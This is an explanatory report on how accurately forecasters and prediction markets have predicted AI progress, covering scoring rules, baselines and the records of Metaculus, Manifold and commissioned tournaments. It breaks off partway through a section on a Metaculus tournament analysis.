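# How Well Forecasters Predict AI Progress

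## How forecasts about AI are made and scored

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) cover what AI systems will be able to do, when, and how they will affect research, business and law. Researchers and commentators have made such forecasts since the field began, mostly in terms too vague to check afterwards. Over the past decade, forecasting websites and research institutes have asked people for probabilities on questions that have a deadline and a written rule for deciding the answer, so anyone can later work out how good the forecasts were. Much of the arithmetic for scoring them comes from meteorology, where Glenn Brier proposed the best-known score in 1950, and most of it can be done by hand.

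### One question, from wording to resolution

Good Judgment Open's *What will be the level of accuracy achieved by the first prize* (2025) is a fairly ordinary example of a forecasting question. Good Judgment Open, a website where members of the public submit forecasts, posted it in July 2025. The question concerned the ARC Prize, a competition in which AI systems are tested on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for measuring and comparing AI systems). According to the organisers, people had collectively scored 100% on such tasks and AI systems far less. Forecasters predicted the winning entry's accuracy by spreading their probability over eight ranges, from under 10% to 85% or more.

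Much of the question's text covers things that might go wrong. The answer comes from one named column of the organisers' leaderboard, disqualified entries do not count, and the closing date moves if the organisers postpone their deadline. Seventeen people made 50 forecasts before the question closed on 4 November. By then the crowd gave a 54% chance to a winning score of at least 20% but under 30%, 28% to the next range up, 13% to the next range down, and a point or two to each of the others. The winning score fell between 20% and 30%. In the final step, which forecasters call resolution, someone compares the written criteria with what happened, and every forecast then gets a score.

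Small choices of wording can change how a forecasting question resolves. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model*, from a programme of the American research organisation RAND, asked about 2023. Because OpenAI might have given its next model a different name, the criteria allowed any true successor to GPT-4 but excluded updates. The model also had to be open to anyone, free or paid. The crowd's final forecast was 2%, and no such model appeared that year. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal in the International* (2021), about the mathematics olympiad, covers only open-source systems, so a gold medal for a closed system would not resolve it.

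The source used to resolve a question can also change. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* relied on a public leaderboard of chatbots. When the leaderboard changed its layout in May 2025, the question's managers had to add a note about which list now counted. Some questions are resolved months after they close, to allow for late data. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, for example, closed one question about AI research papers at the end of 2022 and scheduled its resolution for April 2023.

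### The forecasters and their aggregate

Seventeen forecasters is a small crowd compared with those on public platforms. Older questions on Good Judgment Open had 154 forecasters on average, and Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023) had 1,229. Platform crowds are made up of whoever chooses to take part. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which has since closed, had 3,433 forecasters over seven seasons and 298 scored questions. They included analysts, subject specialists and members of the public. People on such sites usually pick which questions to answer, which makes their scores harder to compare.

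Superforecasters are people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that had large numbers of volunteers answer geopolitical questions in the 2010s and identified the best forecasters. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports the researchers' findings that these forecasters scored higher on intelligence and political knowledge than an already well-above-average group and had more open-minded habits of thought. They also spent longer deliberating and updating, and benefited from training in probability and working in teams. Since their records rest mostly on geopolitics, it is unclear how much of their skill carries over to AI.

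Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of the subject, here usually AI, regardless of their forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 people, including both superforecasters and domain experts, forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The labels can overlap, since superforecasters and AI researchers can also post on Metaculus.

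The forecast that gets quoted is normally an aggregate of many individual forecasts, and sites calculate it differently. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a consensus line that is the mean of the most recent 40% of current forecasts, or about seven people on a question with 17 forecasters. Until August 2022 the site used the median instead. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. The choice between mean and median can matter. If five people say 10%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 95%, the median is 15% and the mean is 30%. Metaculus has also run a second aggregate that gives more weight to people with better records and then "extremises" the result, pushing it away from the middle to offset known human biases.

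One reason to combine forecasts is that, under squared error, the mean forecast never does worse than its members do on average. Suppose three people give 50%, 70% and 90% to an event that happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. The mean forecast, 70%, has a squared error of 0.09. The gap is exactly the variance of the three forecasts, which can't be negative. The mean can easily do worse than the best forecaster, though, and if all the forecasters are biased in the same direction, the mean will be too. Metaculus adds that a crowd median is less noisy than the individual forecasters in it and updates more often.

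### Three scoring rules

For a binary question (yes or no), the Brier score is the squared difference between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier = (*p* − *o*)², averaged over questions

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Picking probabilities uniformly at random averages 0.33 whatever happens, because the average of *p*² between 0 and 1 is one third. "No better than chance" can therefore mean either 0.25 or the worse score of 0.33.

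All Brier scores in this report use the version that runs from 0 to 1. Brier originally defined the score as a sum over all possible answers. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines it the same way, and Good Judgment Open also uses this sum. On a yes/no question, the sum is twice the score used here, so always forecasting 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

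The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = ln(*p* of the actual outcome)

Higher is better, and zero is perfect. The two rules mostly agree about moderate forecasts and part ways at the extremes.

| Forecast | Brier if it happens | Brier if it does not | Log if it happens | Log if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
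| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | −0.001 | −6.9 |

When an event does not happen, a forecast of 99.9% gets almost the same Brier score as a forecast of 99%, but its log score is 2.3 points worse. A forecast of 100% gets a log score of minus infinity, which later successes cannot offset.

Continuous questions, whose answer is a number or a date, need a rule for whole distributions. The usual one is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. If *F*(*y*) is the probability the forecaster gave to the answer being *y* or less, and the answer turns out to be *x*, then

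CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*y*) − 1{*y* ≥ *x*})² d*y*

where 1{*y* ≥ *x*} is 1 for values of *y* at or above *x* and 0 below. Lower is better. This looks worse than it is: the formula treats the forecast as a long row of yes/no questions, one for each possible threshold, and adds up their Brier scores.

The ARC Prize question gives a rough version of this with seven thresholds, starting with whether the winner would score below 10%, then below 15%, and so on up to below 85%. Adding up the crowd's published percentages below each threshold (rounded figures, which total 101) gives 1%, 2%, 15%, 69%, 97%, 98% and 100%. The winning score was below only the last four thresholds, and the squared errors average 0.017. A forecaster who had put equal weight on all eight ranges would have averaged 0.098.

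If the crowd's 28% on the range from 30% to 45% were swapped with its 2% on the range from 65% to 85%, the average would rise from 0.017 to 0.040, because the misplaced probability would be further from the truth. The log score would not change, since the crowd would still have 54% on the right range. Statisticians disagree about which behaviour is better. Gneiting and Raftery recount that José Bernardo argued in 1979 for counting only the probability near the true value, while atmospheric scientists wanted credit for near misses. The choice of score mattered when Metaculus compared its two aggregates on AI questions. They scored about the same by CRPS, but the plain median did better by the log score, which penalises overconfidence more heavily.

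All three rules are "strictly proper", which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating exactly what he or she believes, and only by doing that. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Suppose someone believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*. The expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The forecaster can't change the second term. The first term reaches its minimum of zero when *p* = *q*. A forecaster who believes the probability is 80% has an expected score of 0.16 if they report 80%, and 0.17 if they report 70% or 90%.

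A scoring rule can seem plausible and still reward dishonest forecasts. One such rule scores forecasters by the probability they placed on the correct answer. In Metaculus's example of rolling a six, the honest forecast of 17% earns 0.72 on average under this rule, while a forecast of 5% earns 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. The log score reverses the order, giving the honest forecast an average of −0.45 and the 5% forecast −0.54. But it guarantees only that honesty gives the best average score. A contest that rewards only the top finisher can still make a gamble worthwhile, whatever scoring rule it uses.

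### Calibration, discrimination and hard questions

A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Calibration is valuable, but a forecaster can have it while knowing almost nothing about any particular question. For example, if 20 of 100 questions resolve yes, a forecaster who gave every question a 20% chance would be well calibrated without having identified which events were more likely.

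Suppose three people forecast the same 100 events, 20 of which happen. Ana gives every event a 20% chance. She is perfectly calibrated and her Brier score is 0.16, but her forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Ben gives 80% to twenty events, of which sixteen happen, and 5% to the other eighty, of which four happen. He is as well calibrated as Ana and gets a better score of 0.07. Chloe gives 60% to every event that will happen and 40% to every event that won't. She separates the two groups perfectly but is terribly calibrated, since all of her 60% events happen and none of her 40% events do. Her score is 0.16, the same as Ana's.

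Chloe can tell likely events from unlikely ones, an ability usually called discrimination, which Ana lacks. Ben has a fair amount of it and also states his confidence correctly. Gneiting and Raftery similarly write that forecasts should be as sharp (concentrated) as possible, subject to being calibrated. A single average score blends the two qualities, so it is useful to have a calibration chart next to it.

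The leftover term in the algebra above, *q*(1 − *q*), makes scores depend on how uncertain the questions are, as well as on the forecaster's skill. A forecaster whose probabilities are exactly right should expect a score of *p*(1 − *p*) on a question with probability *p*: 0.25 at 50%, 0.21 at 70%, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.02 at 98%. Nobody can do better on average without more information. Two flawless forecasters can therefore score 0.24 and 0.03 purely because one faced toss-ups and the other near-certainties. Metaculus used this point to defend a crowd score of 0.207 on AI questions, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect a worse score than that whenever the probability is between about 30% and 70%.

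One reader of that analysis objected to the phrase "true probability" because, with full information, even a coin flip has a probability of 0 or 1. The objection is fair, so the *p* in the formula has to mean something like the best probability anyone could have reached with the information available at the time. Nobody can observe that, so when a crowd scores badly on AI questions, we can't tell from the score alone whether its judgement was poor or the subject was hard.

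For the same reason, average scores from different sets of questions do not compare well. Gneiting and Raftery call scores directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same situations. *Scoring Rules*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, points out that someone judged on an average Brier score does best to skip any question likely to worsen that average. One remedy is to compare people only with others who answered the same question. Metaculus's Peer score does this by averaging the differences between one forecaster's log score and everybody else's. This accounts well for difficulty, but it measures a forecaster only against whoever else took part.

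### What counts as a good score

The other remedy is a baseline, a simple rule that forecasters ought to beat. Meteorologists express the result as a skill score. Gneiting and Raftery give it as

Skill = (forecaster's score − baseline's score) / (perfect score − baseline's score)

which is 1 for perfection, 0 for a tie with the baseline and negative for anything worse. Everything then depends on the baseline.

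The weakest baseline is a constant forecast of 50%. Ana beats it (0.16 against 0.25, a skill of 36%) just by knowing that most of these events don't happen. A harder baseline to beat is the base rate, the share of similar questions that resolve yes. Against that, Ana's skill is zero and Ben's drops from 72% to 56%. A base rate calculated from the questions under study after they have resolved contains information no forecaster had, while one from older questions may not fit the new ones. New kinds of question keep appearing in AI, so people can argue at length over which past events count as similar.

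On continuous questions, the baseline equivalent to 50% is a uniform distribution, which spreads probability evenly over the permitted range. Its CRPS depends on where the answer falls. On a range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it is 0.083 if the answer is in the exact middle and 0.33 if it is at either end, so whoever sets the range helps determine how hard the baseline is to beat. Metaculus says a uniform forecast is "pretty easy to beat", but it can still win on a single question by luck. Peter Muehlbacher, a research scientist at Metaculus, gives the example of a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice, which assigns the actual result more probability than a uniform forecast does only two times in three. Averaging a crowd's scores is therefore a better measure than counting how often it beats the uniform forecast.

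Timing further complicates the comparison. In the last crowd forecast for Metaculus' question about when OpenAI would announce GPT-5, the median was 14 August 2025 and the middle half of the probability ran from 30 July to 12 September. The announcement came on 7 August, one week before the median, but the crowd's Baseline score was only 7.0, on a scale where a uniform forecast scores 0. The question had opened in March 2023, and Metaculus averages scores over a question's whole scheduled life, so the score includes the long period when people knew little. Metaculus also assigns a score of zero to the time between an early resolution and the planned close, which was about nine months here. The crowd's Peer score, which compares it with other forecasters on the question, was 59.2. Its average Peer score across the site is 12.9, according to Metaculus.

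Two baselines use recent history. The "no change" rule assumes that things will stay as they are, and the trend rule assumes that they will keep changing at the current pace. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that individual participants in the 2022 tournament failed to beat either rule, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that continued much as before. Forecasters may be able to beat a baseline of 50% on every question just by knowing that most dramatic events don't happen by the deadline. Beating the "no change" rule requires predicting some of the changes without too many false alarms, and beating the trend rule requires predicting when the trend will shift.

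How a crowd compares with a baseline also depends on what happened. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which concerned a set of hard mathematics problems, resolved no. At one point the crowd's forecast was 14%, for a Brier score of about 0.02. That is far better than the 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%, and slightly worse than the perfect score of 0 for always predicting no change. On Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025), which resolved yes, always predicting no change would have scored 1, the worst possible score.

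## The record on public forecasting platforms

Two questions are too few to judge a crowd's accuracy. Between July 2021 and May 2023, two outside analysts and then Metaculus itself each scored the crowd's forecasts across dozens of the site's AI questions. Prieto (2023) reviewed these analyses in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* before analysing the prize tournament itself. He summarised them as showing that the crowd did better than chance on AI questions but worse than it did across the whole site. The numbers in the three analyses are mostly consistent, and the disagreement has been about which of them to quote and what baseline a forecaster should have to beat.

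### Sixty-four questions in 2021

The July 2021 analysis began with 259 Metaculus questions about AI, 90 of them from a separate section of the site where fewer people took part. Most of the 259 had not resolved, including some well past the date they were due to resolve. That left 64 usable questions: 41 yes/no questions about whether some development would happen by a deadline, 16 with a numerical answer and 7 with a date as the answer.

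For each question, the analyst took the crowd's forecast a quarter of the way from opening to closing. The answer is often obvious near closing, so an accurate forecast then shows little skill. Using an earlier forecast avoids this problem, but few forecasts had been made by that point. The median question had 12 in the separate section and 39 elsewhere.

On the 41 yes/no questions, which all ran for less than a year and typically for about eleven weeks, the crowd gave an average probability of 43%. That implies about 17.5 events, but only 11 (27%) happened. Despite this, the crowd's Brier score of 0.2027 was almost the same as the 0.2032 expected if its probabilities had been exactly right, so the score alone would suggest excellent calibration.

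Both results can be true because the expected score depends only on how uncertain the forecasts were. Subtracting the average excess of 16 percentage points from every forecast would have improved the score by 0.16², or about 0.025, to roughly 0.178. So the crowd had some idea which developments were more likely, but expected too many of them to happen. The more sceptical forecasters were closer to the actual total, with the 25th-percentile forecasts adding up to 13.7 events.

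The analyst put the chance of 11 or fewer events at about 2.5% if the questions were independent, but called the evidence weak, partly because AI developments tend to speed up or slow down together.

On the 16 numerical questions, eight answers pointed to faster progress than forecast and eight to slower. But only two answers fell inside the middle half of the forecast distribution, compared with the eight or so expected from a calibrated crowd. Both came from questions about how many papers researchers would publish on a topic in a given year, which a forecaster can largely answer by extending the trend.

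Forecasters missed some questions for reasons that had little to do with AI research. On one question, demand from bitcoin miners raised the price of graphics chips, which put the answer far outside the expected range. On another, a benchmark score did not change, apparently because nobody had tried to improve it. On a third, a system met the technical requirements, but its makers had not submitted the work to a journal, which the question also required.

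### Why early resolutions mislead on date questions

The seven resolved date questions seem to contradict the yes/no results. Six of the seven events came earlier than the crowd's median date, and five of those came before its 25th-percentile date. Taken alone, these results suggest that the crowd badly underestimates AI progress.

A date question resolves when the event happens, so early arrivals enter the record first. Suppose a crowd gives each of twenty milestones a 25% chance of arriving within five years and a 50% chance of arriving within ten, and suppose those probabilities are exactly right. After five years, about five milestones will have arrived, each at least five years before its median date, and the other fifteen or so will still be pending. Anyone who scores only the resolved questions will wrongly conclude that the crowd expects milestones far too late.

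The 2021 analysis corrected for this by including all 41 date questions, resolved or not, and checking the probability the crowd had given each of resolving by the time of the analysis.

| Crowd's chance that the question would have resolved by then | Questions | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| 75% or more | 5 | 2 |

The crowd's probabilities imply that about 6 to 8.5 of the 11 questions in the lower three rows would have resolved, but only 4 did. The 30 questions in the top row are harder to judge, because some may have had a 1% chance and others 20%. Commenters on one of the questions in the bottom row also thought that it should already have resolved, and counting it would nearly eliminate the shortfall. The correction therefore replaces apparently strong evidence that the crowd expected progress too late with weak evidence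 that it expected progress too early.

Yes/no questions with a deadline can have a milder form of the same problem, because they can resolve "yes" at any time but usually can't resolve "no" until the deadline. The resolved questions would then include too many events that happened. On the 41 yes/no questions, fewer events happened than the crowd predicted, so this bias can't explain the overestimate.

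### The "near chance" dispute

In March 2023 another outside analyst, who compiled statistics on more than 5,000 Metaculus questions, noticed from the site's public track-record page that the crowd did worse on AI questions than on questions overall. Its Brier score, averaged over the life of each question, was 0.237 in the "artificial intelligence" category and 0.126 across all subjects. Always predicting 50% scores 0.25, so the analyst described the crowd as close to random in that category. The analyst also praised Metaculus, and noted that its weighted aggregate did much better and that other categories also contained AI questions.

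Metaculus (2023) published its reply on 30 May. Three staff members pooled questions from four AI categories, which gave them 64 yes/no questions and 88 continuous ones. The 2021 total was also 64, by coincidence.

| Analysis | Questions | When scored | Crowd | Weighted aggregate | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 41 yes/no | A quarter of the way through | 0.203 | – | 0.25 |
| March 2023 | One AI category, yes/no | Average over question's life | 0.237 | 0.168 | 0.25 |
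| Metaculus, May 2023 | 64 yes/no | Average over question's life | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
| Metaculus, May 2023 | 88 continuous (CRPS) | Average over question's life | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

The choice of categories accounts for most of the difference between 0.237 and 0.207. By April 2023, the track-record page listed 46 yes/no questions in the "artificial intelligence" category, with a crowd score of 0.234, and 64 in any AI category, with a score of 0.210. The 18 extra questions must have averaged about 0.15. Metaculus had good reason to include them because they were also about AI, but a score that changes this much when 18 questions are added is not very precise.

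The choice between the plain crowd and the weighted aggregate matters more. In the same April figures, the weighted aggregate, which favours forecasters with better records, scored 0.160 on AI questions against the crowd's 0.210. Across the whole site the two were almost level, at 0.122 and 0.127. Perhaps a minority of forecasters with strong records understood AI better than everyone else, or perhaps the aggregate was lucky on a few dozen questions. The plain crowd did slightly better on the continuous questions, which doesn't support the first explanation.

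The scores also depend on when forecasts are scored. If a crowd gives an event a 50% chance for nine months, then 95% for the final month, and the event happens, the crowd's Brier score is 0.25 a quarter of the way through, 0.0025 at the close, and 0.225 averaged over the question's life. Metaculus used the average. On the site's 64 AI questions, the crowd's score a tenth of the way through was 0.226, and the weighted aggregate's was 0.182. The second figure matches the time-averaged score Metaculus published in May, so the gap between 0.160 and 0.182 may come from different ways of handling timing.

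The outside analyst's conversion suggests that 0.207 is close to chance in practical terms. Someone who gave 54% to every event that went on to happen and 46% to every event that didn't would score 0.210, and replacing 50% with 46% or 54% would seldom change a decision. The equivalent figures for the weighted aggregate's 0.160 are 60% and 40%.

The conversion is arithmetically correct, but it may make the forecasts sound less useful than they are. A forecaster who gives one set of events a 30% chance and another set 70%, and is right about both frequencies, also scores 0.21, yet those forecasts would help someone choosing between the two sets. Metaculus also ran a simulation that assumed the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, and the simulated crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The real score was therefore a little worse than a perfectly calibrated crowd should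 expect, but luck could explain the difference. However, 64 questions are too few to rule out a fair amount of real miscalibration.

The result on continuous questions is firmer. Metaculus resampled its 88 questions many times and found less than a 0.1% chance of the crowd doing as badly as a uniform forecast. This is compatible with the 2021 finding that the crowd's numerical ranges were far too narrow, because CRPS penalizes narrow ranges only lightly when they land near the answer. On a scale from 0 to 1 with an answer of 0.2, a uniform forecast scores about 0.173, very near the average baseline in Metaculus's table. A forecaster who was certain that the answer would be 0.3 scores 0.10, not far from the crowd's average, and easily beats the uniform forecast despite being extremely overconfident. One of the Metaculus authors acknowledged, in replies to readers, that the crowd had been overconfident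 on the continuous AI questions where it did worst.

### Many forecasts, few questions

Metaculus's analysis covers 24,180 forecasts, but the sample for judging accuracy is 152 questions, or 64 for the claim in dispute. The effective sample is smaller if several questions depended on the same developments. The forecasts came from 2,052 people on the yes/no questions and 1,114 on the continuous ones, presumably with some overlap. The yes/no questions had about 164 forecasts each, all tested against the same outcome. Adding another hundred people to a question would make the median steadier but would not add outcomes to test it against.

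The questions also cover a wide range of topics, including new AI capabilities, funding for laboratories, legislation, export bans, company strategy, hardware and the popularity of research fields. Metaculus argued that forecasters need to understand factors such as access to hardware to predict when more powerful systems will arrive, but it accepted that doing well on the whole collection doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question. A crowd could easily be good at predicting publication counts and poor at predicting capabilities, and its average score wouldn't show the difference.

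Metaculus was also evaluating its own forecasts. One reader called this an obvious conflict of interest and asked for the data and code so that others could reproduce the results. A staff member pointed to the site's public data interface and offered to share the code, which was untidy and part of a larger project. The main yes/no figure has some outside support, because the analyst who had started the argument got almost the same number from the track-record page. But both analyses used scores that Metaculus had calculated or data that it had supplied.

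### Accuracy further from resolution

People usually consult AI forecasts to learn about events years away, but a score averaged over a question's life includes forecasts made in its last weeks. A reader of the March 2023 analysis asked how forecasts made further in advance had scored. The analyst replied with figures from the track-record page for the "artificial intelligence" category.

| Time before resolution | AI questions | Crowd, AI | Weighted aggregate, AI | Crowd, all subjects |
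|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 0.092 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 0.145 |
| 3 years | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 | 0.133 |

Six months out, the crowd's AI forecasts were barely better than a constant 50%, and a year out they were slightly worse. The scores in the all-subjects column are based on many more questions (334 at one year, for example) and worsen more slowly with longer horizons.

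The AI rows contain too few questions to support strong conclusions. The one-year row has 13. If one question that the crowd gave an 80% chance had resolved yes instead of no, the row's average would have fallen from 0.254, which is worse than a coin flip, to 0.208, which is about as good as the crowd's overall record. The three-year row has one question, on which the crowd's forecast was off by 54 percentage points and the weighted aggregate's by 8.

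The rows also contain different questions, because only a question that was open a year before its resolution can have a one-year score. Across the site, questions that stay open longer resolve yes somewhat less often, which makes a good score easier to get. This may be why the weighted aggregate scores better on AI a year before resolution (0.107) than a month before (0.142), since its forecasts are unlikely to have become worse as resolution approached.

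The March 2023 analysis also looked for features that correlated with bad forecasts. On 33 AI questions, the crowd did worse where its probability had moved a lot without the crowd becoming much more certain. A simple explanation is that hard questions produce surprising news, which causes both the movement and the errors. The correlation was also the only one of 17 to reach statistical significance, at a level that chance would produce about once in 20 tries.

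### Base rates as the opponent

Every comparison so far has used the weakest baseline, which is a forecast of 50% or the equivalent for continuous questions. Metaculus has since said that 70% of the questions in its main feed resolve "no".

The 41 yes/no questions from 2021 allow a stricter test. Eleven of them resolved in favour of the development happening, a base rate of 27%. Someone who had ignored the details and given every development a 27% chance would have scored

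(11/41) × 0.73² + (30/41) × 0.27² ≈ 0.196

which is slightly better than the crowd's 0.203. In terms of the skill score, the crowd goes from 19% better than a coin to 3% worse than the base rate.

Nobody knew that rate in advance, but any constant forecast between about 19% and 35% would have matched or beaten the crowd on those questions. A rough guess that three in ten such developments come true would have been enough. The difference between 0.196 and 0.203 over 41 questions is far too small to show that the base rate is a more accurate forecast than the crowd's.

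The "artificial intelligence" category gives a similar result. About 36.5% of its yes/no questions resolved yes, so a constant forecast at that rate would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the crowd's 0.237 but worse than the weighted aggregate's 0.168. For the 64 questions in Metaculus's reply, the crowd's advantage over a constant forecast depends on how many resolved yes. If 30% did, as on the main feed, a constant forecast would have scored 0.21 and the crowd would have almost no advantage. If the share was nearer 38%, a constant forecast would have scored about 0.236 and the crowd would have a moderate advantage. The weighted aggregate, at 0.182, beats the constant forecast in both cases.

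A fairer version of the test allows the base rate only the information available at the time. In April 2023 the analyst behind the "close to random" remark tried this with Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for estimating a probability from a short record:

*p* = (1 + number of past questions that resolved yes) / (2 + number of past questions)

The formula gives 50% when there are no past questions. After ten questions, three of which resolved yes, it gives 4/12, or 33%. For each new question, the analyst counted only questions that shared a category with it and had resolved before it appeared.

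On AI questions this rule scored 0.248, about the same as answering 50% every time. The crowd scored 0.210 and the weighted aggregate 0.160. The question sets differed slightly, with 56 questions for the rule and 64 for the forecasters, but this difference is probably too small to explain the crowd's lead. Within the "artificial intelligence" category the rule scored 0.271, worse than answering 50% every time, so the early questions were a poor guide to the later ones.

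The analyst also tried a version in which the forecast moves steadily towards 0% or 100%, whichever was nearer at the start, as the closing date approaches. On one series of seven AI questions this scored 0.048, much better than the crowd's 0.203. But on all the AI questions, about 50 of them, it scored 0.285, which is worse than forecasting 50% every time.

So the crowd beat the base rate that a forecaster could have calculated in advance, and roughly tied with the base rate calculated afterwards. This was probably partly because the crowd had a sense of how often AI developments happen before the formula had enough data to estimate it well. There is less evidence that the unweighted crowd could also tell which developments would happen, though the 2021 questions show a slight sign of it. The evidence is stronger for the weighted aggregate.

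### Prediction markets since 2023

Since 2023, public interest has moved towards prediction markets, where people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens. The price of a share serves as an estimate of the event's probability. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, while Manifold uses a play currency called mana. All three have questions about AI.

The largest AI-specific record is an unofficial analysis, *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* It scores the prices of Manifold's resolved yes/no markets three days after opening, halfway through, and three days before resolution. An AI model collected the markets. The table gives skill scores measured against each topic's base rate.

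| Manifold topic | Markets | Resolved yes | 3 days after opening | Halfway | 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4,215 | 32% | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 37% | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.631 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 34% | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 |
| ChatGPT | 333 | 37% | 0.305 | 0.403 | 0.671 |
| AI safety | 464 | 24% | 0.109 | 0.275 | 0.656 |
| US politics | 6,146 | 36% | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 |

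For the AI topic, these figures correspond to Brier scores of about 0.18, 0.15 and 0.08. AI ranked 42nd of the 100 most common topics on the early measure, behind US politics and close to sport. AI therefore looks fairly typical in difficulty, whereas on Metaculus in 2023 it looked unusually hard to forecast. Scores were better on questions about particular companies and products than on questions about AI safety, perhaps because the former depend on announcements that traders can anticipate.

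With thousands of markets, sample size is less of a worry here than on Metaculus, but the method relies on hindsight. The writer excluded markets that lasted less than a week or attracted fewer than three traders, and a reader pointed out that nobody can know either of these things when a market is new. The halfway point and the final three days also depend on a resolution date that traders often couldn't have known. The writer tried to fix these problems, found that each fix created others, and decided to withdraw the post. The figures are still useful as a rough guide, mainly for comparing topics that all went through the same filter.

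Across all of Manifold's subjects, early prices were about 8 percentage points too high on average, and the excess shrank to 1 point near resolution. The early excess resembles the overestimate in the 2021 Metaculus questions, but much of Manifold's excess may have come from more than 6,000 markets on New Year's resolutions, only 16% of which resolved yes. Soon after opening, markets that took a year to resolve were hardly more informative than the base rate.

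Nobody appears to have published a comparable AI record for Kalshi or Polymarket, or a new analysis of Metaculus's AI questions since the one from 2023. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket, sorts markets into subjects such as sports, politics and crypto, but has no category for AI. It puts technology launches under "Other" with celebrity events and meme markets, and that category makes up 42.5% of the Polymarket total. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) tests an AI forecasting system on 322 prediction market questions, some of them about AI, but pools these with questions about politics and economics. *AI forecasting in 2026* is about how accurately AI systems forecast general questions rather than how accurately people forecast AI.

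According to DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* (2026), Kalshi and Polymarket both run a monthly market on which company has the top-ranked AI model on a public leaderboard, and Anthropic won in February and March. These markets would supply some data for scoring forecasts, but a year of them gives only twelve outcomes, and a scorer would need to include the obvious baseline of betting on the previous month's winner.

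Platforms are hard to compare because their questions rarely match. In *Calibration City*, a developer who goes by wasabipesto describes matching 931 markets on Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket that covered equivalent questions. No platform did best on every subject. Metaculus did best on science, while Kalshi and Polymarket did well on sport. The write-up gives no separate result for AI, although one donor had urged the developer to track forecasts about AI capabilities and companies. The donor worried that a record built from short markets might reveal little about the AI questions he cared about most, which had long horizons. The developer agreed that past accuracy might not carry over.

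In Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, the finance researcher Richard Borghesi says markets could supplement expert judgement on scientific subjects but are less informative when traders lack specialist knowledge. The article compares market prices with specialists' views on disease outbreaks, climate and quantum computing. It mentions bets on AI but doesn't compare them with specialists' views.

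## Commissioned contests with few questions, 2019 to 2023

The belief that forecasters underestimate progress on AI benchmarks comes largely from two contests funded by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. The organisers of each contest wrote the questions in advance and offered prizes for accuracy, whereas people on public platforms mostly choose their own questions and earn nothing. Both contests were small, and the results of the larger one are more complicated than the belief suggests.

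### A tournament on four kinds of indicator

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, which opened a tournament in December 2020. According to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), the tournament offered $50,000 in prizes and had three rounds of about 30 questions each, covering the short, medium and long term. The largest prize, $20,000, was for the top five forecasters across all three rounds. Open Philanthropy also arranged a $121,124 contract with the forecasting company Hypermind, which ran the questions in parallel.

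The questions covered AI benchmarks, computing power, research papers and economic indicators. For example, forecasters predicted the performance per dollar of graphics chips, the number of preprints posted in a given subfield, and the value of certain technology companies.

Entrants had to answer every question to qualify for a prize, so nobody could improve their score by skipping the hard ones. But Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress discussion* explains that questions running beyond about mid-February 2022 would not count towards the prizes, even though Metaculus told entrants that these long-range questions might be the most important for understanding the future of AI.

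By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Prieto analysed those 69, each of which had between 25 and 100 forecasters. He scored only the Metaculus half of the project, using the site's weighted aggregate at the time each question closed.

### Scores against a uniform forecast

Prieto used a version of the log score that compares the crowd with a uniform distribution:

Score = log₂(*f*(*x*) / *u*(*x*))

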